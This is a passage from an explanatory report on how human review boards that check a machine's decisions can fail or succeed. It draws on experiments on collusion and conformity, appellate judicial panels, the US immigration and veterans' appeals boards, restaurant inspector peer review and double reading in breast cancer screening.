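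The result is fragile. The payoffs in euros were imaginary, participants received snacks, and the harm to society was the experimenter tearing up a sheet of blank paper. The statistical test also treated 178 bribes as independent observations, although the same people made several decisions. But the finding fits the messages in Schikora's experiment, where officials communicated mainly to agree on a profitable strategy.

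### Partners who lie for each other

Two colleagues can profit from each other's false reports without a bribe from a firm. In *The collaborative roots of corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) had one player roll a die in private and report the number to a partner, who then rolled in private and reported a number too. If the numbers matched, each player earned that number in euros; otherwise, neither earned anything. The partner resembles a reviewer who is paid only if she confirms a colleague's figures.

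Honest players would report matches in 16.7% of rounds on average. People who played both roles alone reported matches in 55% of rounds, and pairs did so in 81.5%. In 10 of the 20 pairs, the second player reported a match in all 20 rounds. This happened in all five pairs whose first player always reported a six, but in only five of the other 15. Weisel and Shalvi interpret an obvious lie by the first player as an invitation to join in. Since each player saw the other's reports, second players may also have influenced first players.

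Paying the second player a fixed €1 per round reduced matches to about 41%, roughly half the rate for pairs who shared the profit but still more than twice the honest rate. Some people therefore lied when only their partner gained. Fixing the first player's pay instead had almost the same effect, although the second player decided whether the numbers matched. An agency that removes a reviewer's bonus for approving claims may still face collusion if her colleague keeps his.

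Weisel and Shalvi found similar levels of lying when they repeated the experiment in the United Kingdom. In *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*, Wouda and colleagues also found a high rate of lying among pairs, but a smaller effect, which they attributed partly to differences between the participants. Du, Ma and colleagues (2021) seated the partners face to face in *Collaborative Settings Increase Dishonesty* and again found more dishonesty in pairs. The direction of the effect has therefore replicated more consistently than its size.

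Colleagues may also reward a reviewer for checking less. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave participants a task in which they could cheat for money, and assigned each a leader who could check their reports. Participants saw leaders who checked less often as more moral, trustworthy and competent, and trusted them with more money in a later game. In a second study, leaders gained these benefits when the cheating was collaborative, but not when it came at the leader's expense. On a board whose members review each other, a member who checks thoroughly could therefore lose some of her colleagues' goodwill.

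### Strategic votes in a laboratory jury

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested the theory of strategic voting in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, using groups of three or six people. Each member had private information about which of two states was true, as a juror might about guilt or innocence. The experimenters varied the number of votes needed to convict and whether members could deliberate before voting.

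Many participants voted strategically under unanimity, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted, but unanimity led to fewer wrongful convictions than majority rule, not more.

A small departure from the predicted behaviour can produce this reversal. In the earlier example of five strategic members under unanimity, reviewers who think a refusal is correct still vote to overturn it 56% of the time, and the board overturns 11.1% of correct refusals. If they do so only 40% of the time, the figure falls to 3.8%, below the 5.8% for majority voting. The result is very sensitive to how many members follow the theory exactly, because one member who votes sincerely is enough to stop a unanimous mistake.

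Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey found that a model called quantal response equilibrium accounted for both individual votes and group decisions in the groups that did not deliberate. The model assumes that people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, especially when they have little to lose. The experiment therefore weakens the argument that unanimity endangers the innocent, but it doesn't make unanimity a good rule for catching a machine's errors. In the 40% example, the board would correct only 53% of wrong refusals under unanimity, compared with 94% under majority voting.

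### Facts that only one member knows

A board can also fail because its members never pool what they know. Psychologists study this with a hidden-profile task, in which the information everyone shares points to the wrong option and the information only individual members hold points to the right one. Suppose three housing reviewers have read different parts of a long file, and all the facts below carry equal weight.

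| Fact | Who knows it | Decision it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll records show a wage this month | All three | Refuse |
| The claimant's form lists a current employer | All three | Refuse |
| A bank statement shows no wage this month | First reviewer | Pay |
| The employer's letter gives an earlier date for the wage | Second reviewer | Pay |
| The job centre registered him as unemployed last month | Third reviewer | Pay |

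All three reviewers know the same two reasons to refuse, and each knows a different reason to pay, so an immediate vote would be 3–0 to refuse even though together they know three reasons to pay. A majority switches to paying only if all three private facts come up in discussion. If each member independently has a 50% chance of mentioning any fact she knows, this happens only 12.5% of the time. At least one member mentions any given shared fact 87.5% of the time, so the discussion mostly repeats what everyone already knew.

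Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members*, describe three further obstacles. Teams bargain over the preferences they held before the discussion, spend more time on shared information, and give more credit to facts that someone else can confirm. All three put a reviewer at a disadvantage if no one else has seen the bank statement. Zercher and colleagues cite a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod for the finding that teams with unevenly distributed knowledge typically fail to process it evenly.

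In their own experiment, 81 teams worked on such a task. Teams with an AI member that held all the information decided more accurately than human teams, but teams whose AI member held only part of it did not. This suggests that access to the complete file helps more than an additional member. It also points to another drawback of splitting a file to prevent collusion, since the decision then depends on members volunteering the parts that don't fit.

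### Estimates that converge

Members who share their conclusions instead of their evidence may come to agree without becoming more accurate. In the first experiment in *Adolescents show collective intelligence*, 147 participants made an estimate alone, agreed on a group answer after discussion, and then gave a second individual estimate. Estimates within groups became strongly correlated after the discussion, but only 76 of the 147 participants gave a better estimate than their first. The group's answer was better than the initial estimate for 96 of them. Errors also fell overall, but the convergence was a poor sign that any particular person had improved.

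Other experiments find clearer gains. In a guessing game in *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, the median error on a scale from 0 to 100 fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after one round of social influence and to 9.8 after a second. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* describes the wider evidence as conflicting and links the effect of social influence to how the initial estimates are distributed.

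An example shows how the same behaviour can produce both results. Three reviewers estimate that an agency underpaid a claimant by €400, €700 and €1,000. After seeing each other's figures, they revise them to €600, €700 and €800. If the true amount is €800, their average individual error falls from €233 to €100. If it is €1,000, the average error stays at €300. In both cases the mean estimate remains €700, so the board's collective estimate is no more accurate, but an outsider would see much closer agreement. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* warns of this danger when most people err in the same direction.

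Agreement can also make a group less willing to listen. *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment in which Julia Minson and Jennifer Mueller asked 252 people to estimate nine quantities, either alone or in pairs. Pairs were slightly more accurate at first, but they were more confident and took less advice from others. After everyone had a chance to revise their estimates, the pairs' advantage was gone. A board that has just reached agreement may similarly give too little weight to a new letter from the claimant.

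### Possible remedies

These experiments give some support to private votes before discussion, but such votes need to have consequences. Schikora's officials chose privately first, but their disagreements still usually ended in a corrupt deal because the first choice wasn't binding. A binding first vote would keep a colleague from talking an honest member out of her veto, but in a hidden-profile task it would lock in the wrong answer. A board might avoid both problems by having members write down the facts they found, discuss them, and then vote in secret.

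Rotating partners should work better against exchanged leniency, which depends on future favours, than against a deal that pays everyone immediately. In Schikora's game, an official who will never meet the firm again earns 4 units more by keeping the bribe and doing nothing in return. Horten formed new groups every round, but 30 seconds of chat still raised the share of bribes that both officials accepted. Her officials profited as soon as they agreed, so they didn't need a continuing relationship.

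An assigned dissenter would ensure that someone raises an objection, but the officials who mentioned harm to the public in Schikora's experiment usually lost the argument. The AI devil's advocate discussed earlier improved accuracy in only one of its four versions, and only slightly. Neither experiment assigned the role to a person, so both offer only indirect evidence about assigned human dissenters.

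The evidence for an outside monitor is more direct. *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws* (Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues, 2026) reports a bribery experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries. Bribery fell substantially when a separate monitor could report and penalise it, because participants expected the monitor to expose them. But paying a monitor separately may not be enough without such powers. In one variant of a dice game, pairs lied at least as much as individuals even though the experimenters told one member to monitor the other and paid that member independently.

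Honesty oaths may help too. According to *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, an oath to be honest reduced cheating, while a commitment to another person had no effect. *Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty* finds that people who tend to follow rules reduce joint cheating and can spread honesty within a group. This is a reason to appoint such people to the board, though an agency would first have to identify them.

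### From student games to standing boards

The stakes in these games were small. Schikora's participants earned an average of €14.37 and faced no punishment for corruption. Doubling the payoffs in Weisel and Shalvi's game did not change how often pairs reported a match, but even the doubled payoffs were tiny compared with the value of a salary or a professional licence. A reviewer who could lose either may be much more reluctant to lie.

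Players in the games could also cheat in every round, whereas most reviewers probably go months without being offered a bribe. The games' corruption rates therefore can't serve as estimates for a housing board. The comparison between one person and two is more informative, because both faced the same temptation. But all the officials in Schikora's game profited from the bribe, so the game is a better model of two signatories who both benefit from approval than of a board whose members gain nothing from it.

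A standing board could resist conformity and collusion better or worse than these groups did. Its members may have professional standards, and they know an auditor could reopen a case. But they also work together for years, which gives them more time to learn to collude. Schikora's pairs, who didn't know each other's names, learned to maintain a corrupt relationship in under 90 minutes.

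## The record of judicial panels, appeal boards and peer inspection

Unlike students in a laboratory game, judges, tribunal members and inspectors hold their posts for years and have to keep working with the same colleagues. But their records seldom show what collegial review adds, because measuring that requires comparing similar cases that differ only in who reviewed them. Random assignment makes this comparison possible in three American institutions: the federal courts of appeals, the Board of Veterans' Appeals and the restaurant inspectorate of King County, Washington. The US Board of Immigration Appeals moved most of its cases from panels to single members without random assignment, so its record is much harder to interpret. All four institutions review human decisions, so their records can't show how automation bias would affect a board.

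### How colleagues change a judge's vote

Three judges hear a typical case in the federal courts of appeals and decide it by majority. The courts assign judges to panels nearly at random, so a Republican president's appointee sometimes sits with two other Republican appointees and sometimes with two Democratic ones. The cases she hears should be similar on average in both settings, so if her voting differs between them, the most likely cause is her colleagues.

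Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman (2004), in *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, used the appointing president's party as a rough measure of a judge's ideology. They hypothesized that judges would vote along party lines in contested areas of law, less so when both colleagues on the panel came from the other party, and more so when all three came from the same party. All three hypotheses held in several areas, including affirmative action, sex discrimination and disability. *Studying Judges with Numbers* (Sunstein, Schkade and colleagues, 2006), the first chapter of a book on the same research, adds that the law constrains judges even in hard cases.

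Epstein, Landes and Posner dispute part of this in *The Behavior of Federal Judges* (2013). They also found that a panel's composition affects its votes and that judges in the minority tend to go along with the majority, but they found no group polarization, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme together.

The disagreement is hard to settle because federal appeals judges almost never decide alone. Suppose a judge sitting alone would favour the plaintiff in 30% of cases. Like-minded colleagues leave this unchanged, but two colleagues from the other party raise it to 45%. Researchers see only the two panel figures, which would be the same if she started at 45% and like-minded colleagues pulled her down to 30%. An agency that wants to know whether its board polarizes could avoid this problem by recording each member's opinion before the board meets.

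*Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging* (Boyd, Epstein and Martin, 2010) compared male and female judges in 13 areas of law by matching otherwise similar cases. It found a consistent difference only in sex discrimination cases, where a male judge was about 10 percentage points less likely to favour the person alleging discrimination. Male judges were significantly more likely to favour that person when a woman sat on the panel with them.

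This second effect, on her colleagues' votes, could change outcomes more than a female judge's own vote does. As a rough illustration, suppose men favour the plaintiff 30% of the time, women do so 40% of the time, and all judges vote independently. A panel of three men would then decide for the plaintiff in 21.6% of cases. Replacing one man with a woman would raise this to 25.8% if her colleagues voted as before, but to 35.2% if they also began to favour the plaintiff 40% of the time.

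Kastellec, in *Racial Diversity and Judicial Influence on Appellate Courts*, found something similar in affirmative action cases. Black judges were more likely than other judges to support such programmes, and adding one Black judge to a panel otherwise without one had a substantial effect on its decisions. Since one judge can't outvote two, this suggests that colleagues changed their votes.

Random assignment supports these findings only if researchers compare comparable panels. Each court draws its panels from its own judges, so comparing a mixed panel in one court with an all-male panel in another could confuse the effect of a female colleague with differences between the courts. In *Appellate court assignments as a natural experiment*, Erikson (2022) reanalysed Boyd and colleagues' data and argued that researchers must restrict their comparisons to take full advantage of random assignment.

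### Persuasion, reluctance to dissent or fear of exposure

If panel members influence each other's votes, the reason matters for the design of a review board. Boyd and colleagues think their results fit an informational account, in which female judges know things about sex discrimination that male judges value when deciding such cases. If so, the panel is pooling knowledge, as a review board should.

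The pattern across areas of law supports this account less than it seems to. In the other 12 areas, men and women did not consistently vote differently, so a female judge had no distinctive position to pass on, by persuasion or otherwise. The pattern helps explain why women vote differently in sex discrimination cases, but not why men then follow them.

Reluctance to dissent is a rival explanation. A judge who dissents has to write a separate opinion and may annoy people she will work with for years, usually without changing the result. This could explain the conformity that Epstein, Landes and Posner found among judges in the minority. It less convincingly explains why two male judges would move towards a female colleague's view, because they already have enough votes to win. They might still give way on a case they care little about, to avoid having to answer a dissent.

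Two judges who expect a reversal may also moderate their decision to keep the third from dissenting, because a dissent can alert a higher court that they have stretched the law. Unlike the others, this explanation predicts that a lone judge will have more influence when the higher court is likely to agree with her. Comparing panels with and without a woman doesn't test this prediction.

Miller and Curry, in *Small-Group Dynamics, Ideology, and Decision Making on the US Courts of Appeals*, found that judges who specialise in an area of law cast votes that depended more on ideology than other judges' votes did. Colleagues who sat with a specialist also tended to vote in line with the specialist's ideology. The specialist may have persuaded them with better arguments, or they may have deferred to her without following the arguments. In either case, a review board that relies on one expert to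 present each case could take on her leanings along with her knowledge.

Each explanation has a different implication for a board that supervises a machine. Persuasion can help the board catch more errors, because a member who spots one can show it to the others. Reluctance to dissent lowers the effective number of votes and looks like agreement from outside. Fear of exposure helps only if someone who can reverse the board's decisions reads its dissents.

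None of the studies of panels can measure how often colleagues moved a judge towards the right answer. A discrimination case has no established correct answer to check a ruling against, and judges of different parties may disagree about which ruling is right.

### The immigration board's move to single members

The Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the US Justice Department, reviews immigration judges' decisions, including asylum refusals. Until March 2002, a single member could not decide an asylum appeal. To clear a large backlog, the department then made review by one member the norm and allowed that member to uphold a decision without writing an opinion.

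The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results in *U.S. Asylum System* (GAO, 2008). The table's figures come from that audit, except for the last column, which gives the success rate recalculated without a mixed category of decisions that did not clearly concern the merits, such as dismissals because nobody filed a brief.

| Fiscal year | Asylum decisions | Average days to decision | Favoured the applicant | Same, without the mixed category |
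|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 12,495 | 797 | 28.7% | 32.1% |
| 1999 | 7,017 | 967 | 19.1% | 27.6% |
| 2000 | 5,670 | 1,093 | 24.9% | 30.8% |
| 2001 | 11,713 | 972 | 16.0% | 29.2% |
| 2002 | 22,846 | 951 | 8.3% | 10.6% |
| 2003 | 23,050 | 774 | 11.1% | 12.3% |
| 2004 | 22,103 | 444 | 8.5% | 9.5% |
| 2005 | 18,408 | 428 | 10.6% | 11.7% |
| 2006 | 15,408 | 417 | 14.3% | 15.3% |

The board decided almost twice as many asylum appeals in 2002 as in 2001, and by 2006 the average appeal took well under half as long as in 2000. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Speedier Rate of Deportation Rulings Assailed* that one member signed more than 50 decisions in a day, or nearly one every ten minutes over nine hours.

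The share of decisions in applicants' favour also fell, from 21% before March 2002 to 10% afterwards. Excluding the mixed category, the yearly success rate stayed close to 30% for four years, then dropped to about 11% in the year of the change. Such an abrupt fall is difficult to explain by a gradual shift in who was applying for asylum. The decline appears to begin in 2001 if mixed decisions are included, because they made up 45% of all decisions that year.

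But the fall does not show what two extra members contribute, because too much else changed at about the same time. According to the Executive Office for Immigration Review's *BIA Restructuring and Streamlining Procedures* (2006), the reform also stopped the board from considering the facts of a case afresh and allowed it to reject an immigration judge's findings of fact only if they were clearly wrong. Three members applying that standard would also have overturned fewer decisions. The period after the reform also followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, which may have affected how officials treated foreign applicants.

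The reform also cut the board from 23 members to 11, and Rees (2008) quotes a former member's complaint that the Attorney General had "hacked off all the liberals". If that is right, the remaining members might have decided against more applicants even if they had still sat in panels of three.

The timing weakens some of these explanations. The American Immigration Lawyers Association reports that the board adopted many of the new procedures in spring 2002, before the final rule took effect. In that period, single-member decisions without an opinion rose from 10% to over 50% of the total, and decisions for the person appealing fell from one in four to one in ten. The new standard of review was not yet in force, so it can't easily explain these changes. However, members may already have known that half of them would lose their seats, which would have given them a reason to please the Attorney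 General. The association's members represent immigrants, so it has an interest in the dispute.

### Why panels seemed so much more generous

The GAO's audit compared panels with single members after the change. From 2004 to 2006, panels favoured the applicant in 52% of their asylum decisions, and single members did so in 7% of theirs. This difference alone does not establish that two extra members make a board seven times more willing to correct a refusal.

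The board's earlier record rules this out. When panels decided all asylum appeals, they favoured the applicant in 21%, far below 52%. The later panels heard only 8% of appeals, and the board did not choose these at random. A practice advisory from the American Immigration Council explains part of the selection. A single member could reverse a decision only in narrow circumstances, such as when a new precedent required it. A member who wanted to reverse for another reason had to send the case to a panel, so the rules moved many promising appeals from the single members' figures to the panels'.

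The GAO could not control for the merits of cases in either comparison. To isolate the effect of the panel, the board would have had to randomly assign some appeals to one member and others to three, with the same members, standard of review and deadlines for both groups.

### More challenges in court

By 2006, after the reform, people were challenging about 30% of the board's decisions in federal court, up from about 5% before 2002, according to the Executive Office for Immigration Review, which runs the board. The courts upheld the board more than 90% of the time, and this rate had not changed significantly. The office presents this as evidence that the quality of the decisions held up.

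The same figures allow a less favourable reading. If people take six times as large a share of the board's decisions to court, and the courts reject the same proportion of those cases as before, then the share of all the board's decisions that the courts reject also rises sixfold. With a rejection rate of 10%, for example, it would rise from 0.5% to 3%.

The office suggests that people went to court to postpone deportation because the board no longer took years to decide. This may explain many of the new cases. But people who mainly want a delay should have weaker cases on average, so the courts should have upheld the board more often. Their rate of upholding the board stayed about the same, which suggests that many of the additional challenges were as strong as the earlier ones. The evidence is thin because the office relied on feedback from courts and government lawyers instead of publishing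 yearly rates.

The office also notes that most of the increase occurred in two regional courts, the Second and Ninth Circuits. These courts already heard the most immigration cases, so the concentration may not point to local causes. Challenges grew by a factor of roughly 2.5 in both the Ninth Circuit and the much smaller Eleventh, and almost fivefold in the Second.

The pressure that led to the reform has since increased. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that people filed nearly 100,000 appeals in the year to September 2025, when the rules provided for 15 board members. If members worked 250 eight-hour days a year, each would have about 18 minutes per appeal when deciding alone and 6 minutes when sitting in threes, not counting their staff's work. In February 2026 the government issued a rule that would have let the board dismiss nearly all appeals without reviewing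 the record, but a federal court vacated key parts of it in March. An agency that gives a board too many cases may therefore first cut the number of members who review each case from three to one, and then let the board dismiss cases without review.

### Quality review at the veterans' board

The Board of Veterans' Appeals hears appeals from veterans who dispute the government's decision on their benefits. A judge signs each decision, and a veteran who loses can go to a specialised court, which may send the case back to the board for a new decision. The board tried to find errors earlier by having a team of staff attorneys review some draft decisions before issuing them.

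*Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used this programme as a natural experiment. Between 2003 and 2016 the board picked 5–10% of its draft decisions at random for review. If the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft. Because selection was random, any later difference between reviewed and unreviewed decisions should be due to the review.

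Across nearly 600,000 cases, the review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court sent decisions back. The estimates were precise, so the lack of a visible effect was not just due to too few cases.

For more than a decade, the veterans' appeals board told Congress and the public that 91–95% of its decisions were accurate. Yet when veterans appealed decisions that the board's reviewers had passed as free of error, the court sent back nearly three quarters of them. Lack of skill is unlikely to explain this, because *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, describes the reviewers as an elite group. It reports that they used an extremely deferential way of counting errors.

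By a rough estimate from these figures, the reviewers flagged only 7–12% of the decisions that the court would have rejected. This assumes that they flagged 5–9% of drafts, that the court would have sent back every one of these on appeal, and that veterans were equally likely to appeal flagged and unflagged decisions. The real figure could be higher if veterans appealed flagged decisions more often, but correcting so few errors, even perfectly, would barely change the court's results.

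Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design. One of them, David Ames, had previously run the review office. The same reviews produced the board's accuracy rate, which the board wanted to be high, so applying the court's stricter standard would have helped veterans but made the board look worse. Like the experts in Visser and Swank's model, the board had a reputation to protect, so it had a reason not to look for its own errors.

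A later audit, *VA Disability Benefits* (GAO, 2023), describes how the reviewers worked by then. An attorney who suspected an error brought it to a meeting, and the team could raise it with the judge only if a majority of the attorneys and their chief agreed it was an error. Officials told the auditors that the team looked only for "undebatable" mistakes. The judge could ignore the advice, and the board did not check whether anyone had corrected the draft.

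This team resembles a review board because its members check one another and vote. But the chief's veto and the ban on debatable errors make problems harder to report, which reduces both false alarms and the number of real errors caught. The team also can't overturn anything, so an error it catches may still reach the veteran.

In fiscal year 2022 the team found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts under the new appeals system, an accuracy rate of 91.9%. Between 2019 and 2022 the court sent back, in whole or in part, more than 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed. According to CCK Law's *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act*, the figure is still about 80%. These rates don't directly contradict the accuracy rate, which comes from a random sample, because the court sees only decisions that someone thought worth challenging.

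A returned decision is also not always wrong. Inadequate explanation of the board's findings accounted for about three quarters of the court's reasons for returning cases. Board officials called this requirement subjective and pointed out that lawyers for the two sides often agree to return a case before any judge has examined it. Some of these veterans may have received the right decision with a poor explanation. The natural experiment therefore shows that the review did not prevent returns, but it can't show how many wrongful refusals the review prevented.

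It also tested one form of review, in which attorneys advised a judge who had already drafted a decision. Three judges with equal votes might have done better, but probably not much better under a rule requiring them to overlook every debatable error. An agency could make the same mistake by telling its board to overturn a machine's decision only when it is undeniably wrong.

### Inspectors who visited restaurants together

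King County, which includes Seattle, has about 11,000 permitted food establishments, according to Elias and Ho's *Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work*. County inspectors decide whether a kitchen violates the health code, and a restaurant owner may reasonably want to know whether another inspector would have decided differently.

*Does Peer Review Work?* (Ho, 2017) reports a randomised trial of peer review among a county's food safety inspectors. Half of the inspectors took part for about four months, while the rest worked as usual. Participants spent one day a week with a randomly chosen colleague and took turns leading inspections, according to Stanford Law School. Each inspector filled out a separate form, and the two then discussed where they differed (Public Health Insider, *Two heads are better than one*, 2016).

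The inspectors disagreed 60% of the time, although they had seen the same kitchens. The county used these disagreements to find parts of the code that staff interpreted differently, and developed guidance and training on them. Ho then compared more than 28,000 inspections that staff in the two groups did alone. Staff in the peer-review group recorded 17–19% more violations, and their results appeared to vary less from one inspector to another. The county later made peer review standard practice.

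The trial therefore measured what inspectors learned from working in pairs, not whether two inspectors catch more than one in a given kitchen. This may be the more useful result for an agency with little money, because a board that met one day a week could improve how its members judge cases alone on the other four. That would cost much less than having three people read every file.

King County's results probably differed from those of the veterans' board partly because the two institutions handled disagreement differently. King County asked inspectors to record every difference and used the common ones in training. The veterans' board told its reviewers to pass over anything debatable, where a second opinion would have been most informative. But the studies also measured different outcomes. Ho and colleagues examined whether an outside court found fewer faults with the veterans' board,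 while the inspection trial counted the inspectors' own findings.

A rise in recorded violations could mean that inspectors were missing fewer hazards or that they had begun to cite harmless conditions. Inspectors who knew that colleagues would watch them every week may also have become stricter to avoid seeming careless. But staff in the comparison group worked for the same department and may have picked up some of the new guidance, which would make the measured effect too small. The county randomly assigned inspectors rather than inspections, so the effective sample is smaller than 28,000.

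### Reversal and agreement without an answer key

The rate at which inspectors disagree sets a minimum for their average error rate. If two inspectors give different answers to a question that has one right answer, at least one of them is wrong, so their average error rate must be at least half their disagreement rate. In King County, a disagreement rate of 60% implies that the average inspector got something wrong at least 30% of the time, assuming the health code has a right answer in each case.

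Inspectors can agree and still be wrong. If two inspectors each miss 20% of violations independently, they will disagree about 32% of violations. If joint training then leads them both to miss the same 20%, they will never disagree about a violation, but each will miss as many as before and they can no longer correct each other. The greater consistency that Ho found could come from better judgement, from inspectors learning to miss the same violations, or from both.

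Reversal rates are just as ambiguous. A board reverses a share *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f* of the decisions it reviews, where *e* is the share that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The reversal rate alone isn't enough to work out *e*, *c* and *f*. The table applies this formula to a fall in reversals from 21% to 10%, like the one at the immigration board, and assumes for illustration that 20% of the original decisions were wrong.

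| | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Decisions reversed | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 65% | 10% | 21% | 15% |
| After, if review became worse | 30% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| After, if review became better | 50% | 0% | 10% | 10% |

The boards in the last two rows both reverse 10% of decisions, but one leaves nearly twice as many wrong as the other. Critics of the immigration board assumed it was roughly like the board in the middle row, and its defenders assumed it was roughly like the one in the last. The board's published figures cannot show which side was right, because nobody independently established which applicants were entitled to asylum. A higher court's verdicts can serve as a substitute, but the court sees only the cases that losing parties bring to it, and its judges also sit as a panel and influence one another.

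Test cases with known answers would get around this problem. In breast screening, patients' later diagnoses supply many of the answers.

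## The record of double reading in breast screening, with and without AI

In most breast screening programmes outside the United States, two readers judge each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), and a third person or a panel settles their disagreements. Follow-up reveals many of the cancers they miss, and programmes screen enough women to detect even a small benefit from a second reader.

Mammogram readers do narrower work than a review board. They look for one disease in one kind of image, and in England they must examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year. A housing reviewer with less practice and vaguer standards might do worse.

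### From two readings to one decision

Each reader decides whether to give a woman a normal result or recall her for further tests. If both choose a normal result, she hears nothing more until the next round. If both choose recall, she normally returns for tests, though some English centres review these cases first. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration by a third reader or a group. A biopsy then establishes whether a recalled woman has cancer. An interval cancer is one that appears after a normal result but before the next screening.

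Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, corresponds to a board's catch rate. Specificity is the share of healthy women the programme doesn't recall, so the false-alarm rate is 100% minus specificity.

Arbitration by a third reader works like a majority vote of three in which the third member votes only if the first two disagree. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) examined the records of 1.1 million Englishwomen and found that readers disagreed about fewer than 4% of them. A programme can therefore get a three-member vote with little more than two readings per woman on average. But the third reader knows that her colleagues disagreed, so her judgement isn't entirely independent of theirs.

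A programme can also skip arbitration and recall every woman whom either reader flags. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports the results of this rule in 99,013 Dutch screenings. The second reader found 82 cancers that the first had missed, raising the total from 616 to 698, but also recalled 530 more women who did not have cancer, or between six and seven for each additional cancer found.

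### What a second reader added in England

English centres use arbitration, and there a second reader was associated with fewer recalls rather than more. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2018), in *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening*, analysed a year of records for 805,206 women at 33 centres in the CO-OPS trial, a study of how readers work. The last column of the table is the difference between the first two.

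| Who decides | Women recalled | Cancers found | Recalled without cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 38,295 | 6,428 | 31,867 |
| Either reader | 49,857 | 7,055 | 42,802 |
| Both readers, then arbitration | 32,863 | 7,055 | 25,808 |

Double reading with arbitration found 627 more cancers than the first reader alone and recalled about 6,000 fewer healthy women. Recalls fell because the second reader also checks the cases the first reader flagged, and if she disagrees with a flag, the arbiters can dismiss it.

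The table makes arbitration look somewhat better than it is, because it counts only cancers that the programme went on to find. A cancer that the first reader flagged and the arbiters dismissed is missing from the first row, even though a single reader would have caught it. The table also treats the first reader as if she had worked alone. In *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?*, Yee quotes the researchers' warning that a single reader might behave differently from one who knows a colleague will read after her. A single reader might read more carefully, as the theory of shared effort predicts, or recall more women to be safe.

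The value of finding the 627 cancers is also uncertain. They were smaller than the others, and 30.5% of them were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts, compared with 22.0% of the cancers that first readers found. Some such cancers would never have harmed the woman, and finding them is called overdiagnosis. A biopsy can confirm that a reader was right about the image without showing that the woman benefited.

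In the English evaluation, each additional cancer took almost 1,300 second readings, but the evaluation didn't estimate what they cost. *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* (Posso, Carles and colleagues, 2016) estimated the cost for 28,636 women in Barcelona. Double reading found 148 cancers and the first reader alone would have found 137, a difference that could be due to chance. Detecting the 11 additional cancers cost €16,684 each, about twice the average of €8,287 under single reading, and six of them were in situ. Posso and colleagues concluded that double reading did not appear cost-effective, though they had no data on whether earlier detection lengthened or improved the women's lives.

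### The cancers that both readers miss

The English records also allow a rough estimate of how often two readers miss the same cancers. When second readers could not see the first reader's verdict, screening found 3,355 cancers, of which the first reader had flagged 3,066 and the second 3,226. Another 724 women received a normal result but had an interval cancer within three years. If all 724 cancers were visible and both readers overlooked them, the first reader missed 25% of all cancers and the second 21%. Two readers with these miss rates and independent errors would have missed about 210 of the same cancers rather than 724, which implies a correlation of about 0.7 between the readers' errors.

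However, an interval cancer may have grown after the screening or been invisible on the image, in which case neither reader made a mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in 37, or 31%. If the same share applied in England, both readers overlooked about 225 visible cancers, compared with about 50 if they had erred independently. The correlation between their errors would then be about 0.46, which by Kish's formula makes two readers worth about 1.4 independent ones.

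Even the lower figure may be too high, because a reader may have flagged some of these cancers before the arbiters dismissed them. Still, the estimate suggests that two experts who read separately miss many of the same cancers, probably because some are hard for anyone to see. A third reader could catch few of the cancers that both missed, since arbitration normally covers only cases that at least one of the first two has flagged.

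### Whether to show the second reader the first verdict

Some English centres hide the first reader's decision from the second (blinding), and others don't. Cooper and colleagues used this variation to examine whether second readers copy the first. When the first reader recalled a woman, second readers disagreed 38.6% of the time if they could not see that decision and 33.0% of the time if they could. So fewer doubtful recalls reached arbitration when the first reader's decision was visible.

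Second readers did not seem to copy normal results. If the first reader had passed a woman at her first screening, the second reader recalled her about 2.3% of the time, with or without blinding. About 95% of first verdicts are normal, so the second reader may learn little from seeing one more, whereas seeing a recall encourages her to search until she finds something suspicious.

Blinded reading was associated with slightly fewer recalls after arbitration (3.96% of women, compared with 4.16% without blinding) and no clear difference in the cancers found. Among recalled women, 22.1% had cancer, compared with 20.6% without blinding. Part of this gap probably reflects differences between centres, because first readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded, even though first readers had no earlier verdict to see. But six centres used both methods, and a separate analysis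 of their 179,573 women gave similar results.

The effect of blinding depends on how disagreements between readers are resolved. Cooper and colleagues summarise Dutch research by Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015), who compared blinded and unblinded reading in a programme that recalled women whenever either reader wanted to. Klompenhouwer's group later asked a third reader to judge the disagreements, to estimate the effect of arbitration.

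| Rule and method | Women recalled | Cancers found (sensitivity) |
|---|---|---|
| Either reader can recall, second reader blinded | 3.3% | 83.1% |
| Either reader can recall, second reader not blinded | 2.9% | 75.5% |
| Third reader settles disagreements, second reader blinded | 2.2% | 76% |
| Third reader settles disagreements, second reader not blinded | 2.3% | 72.7% |

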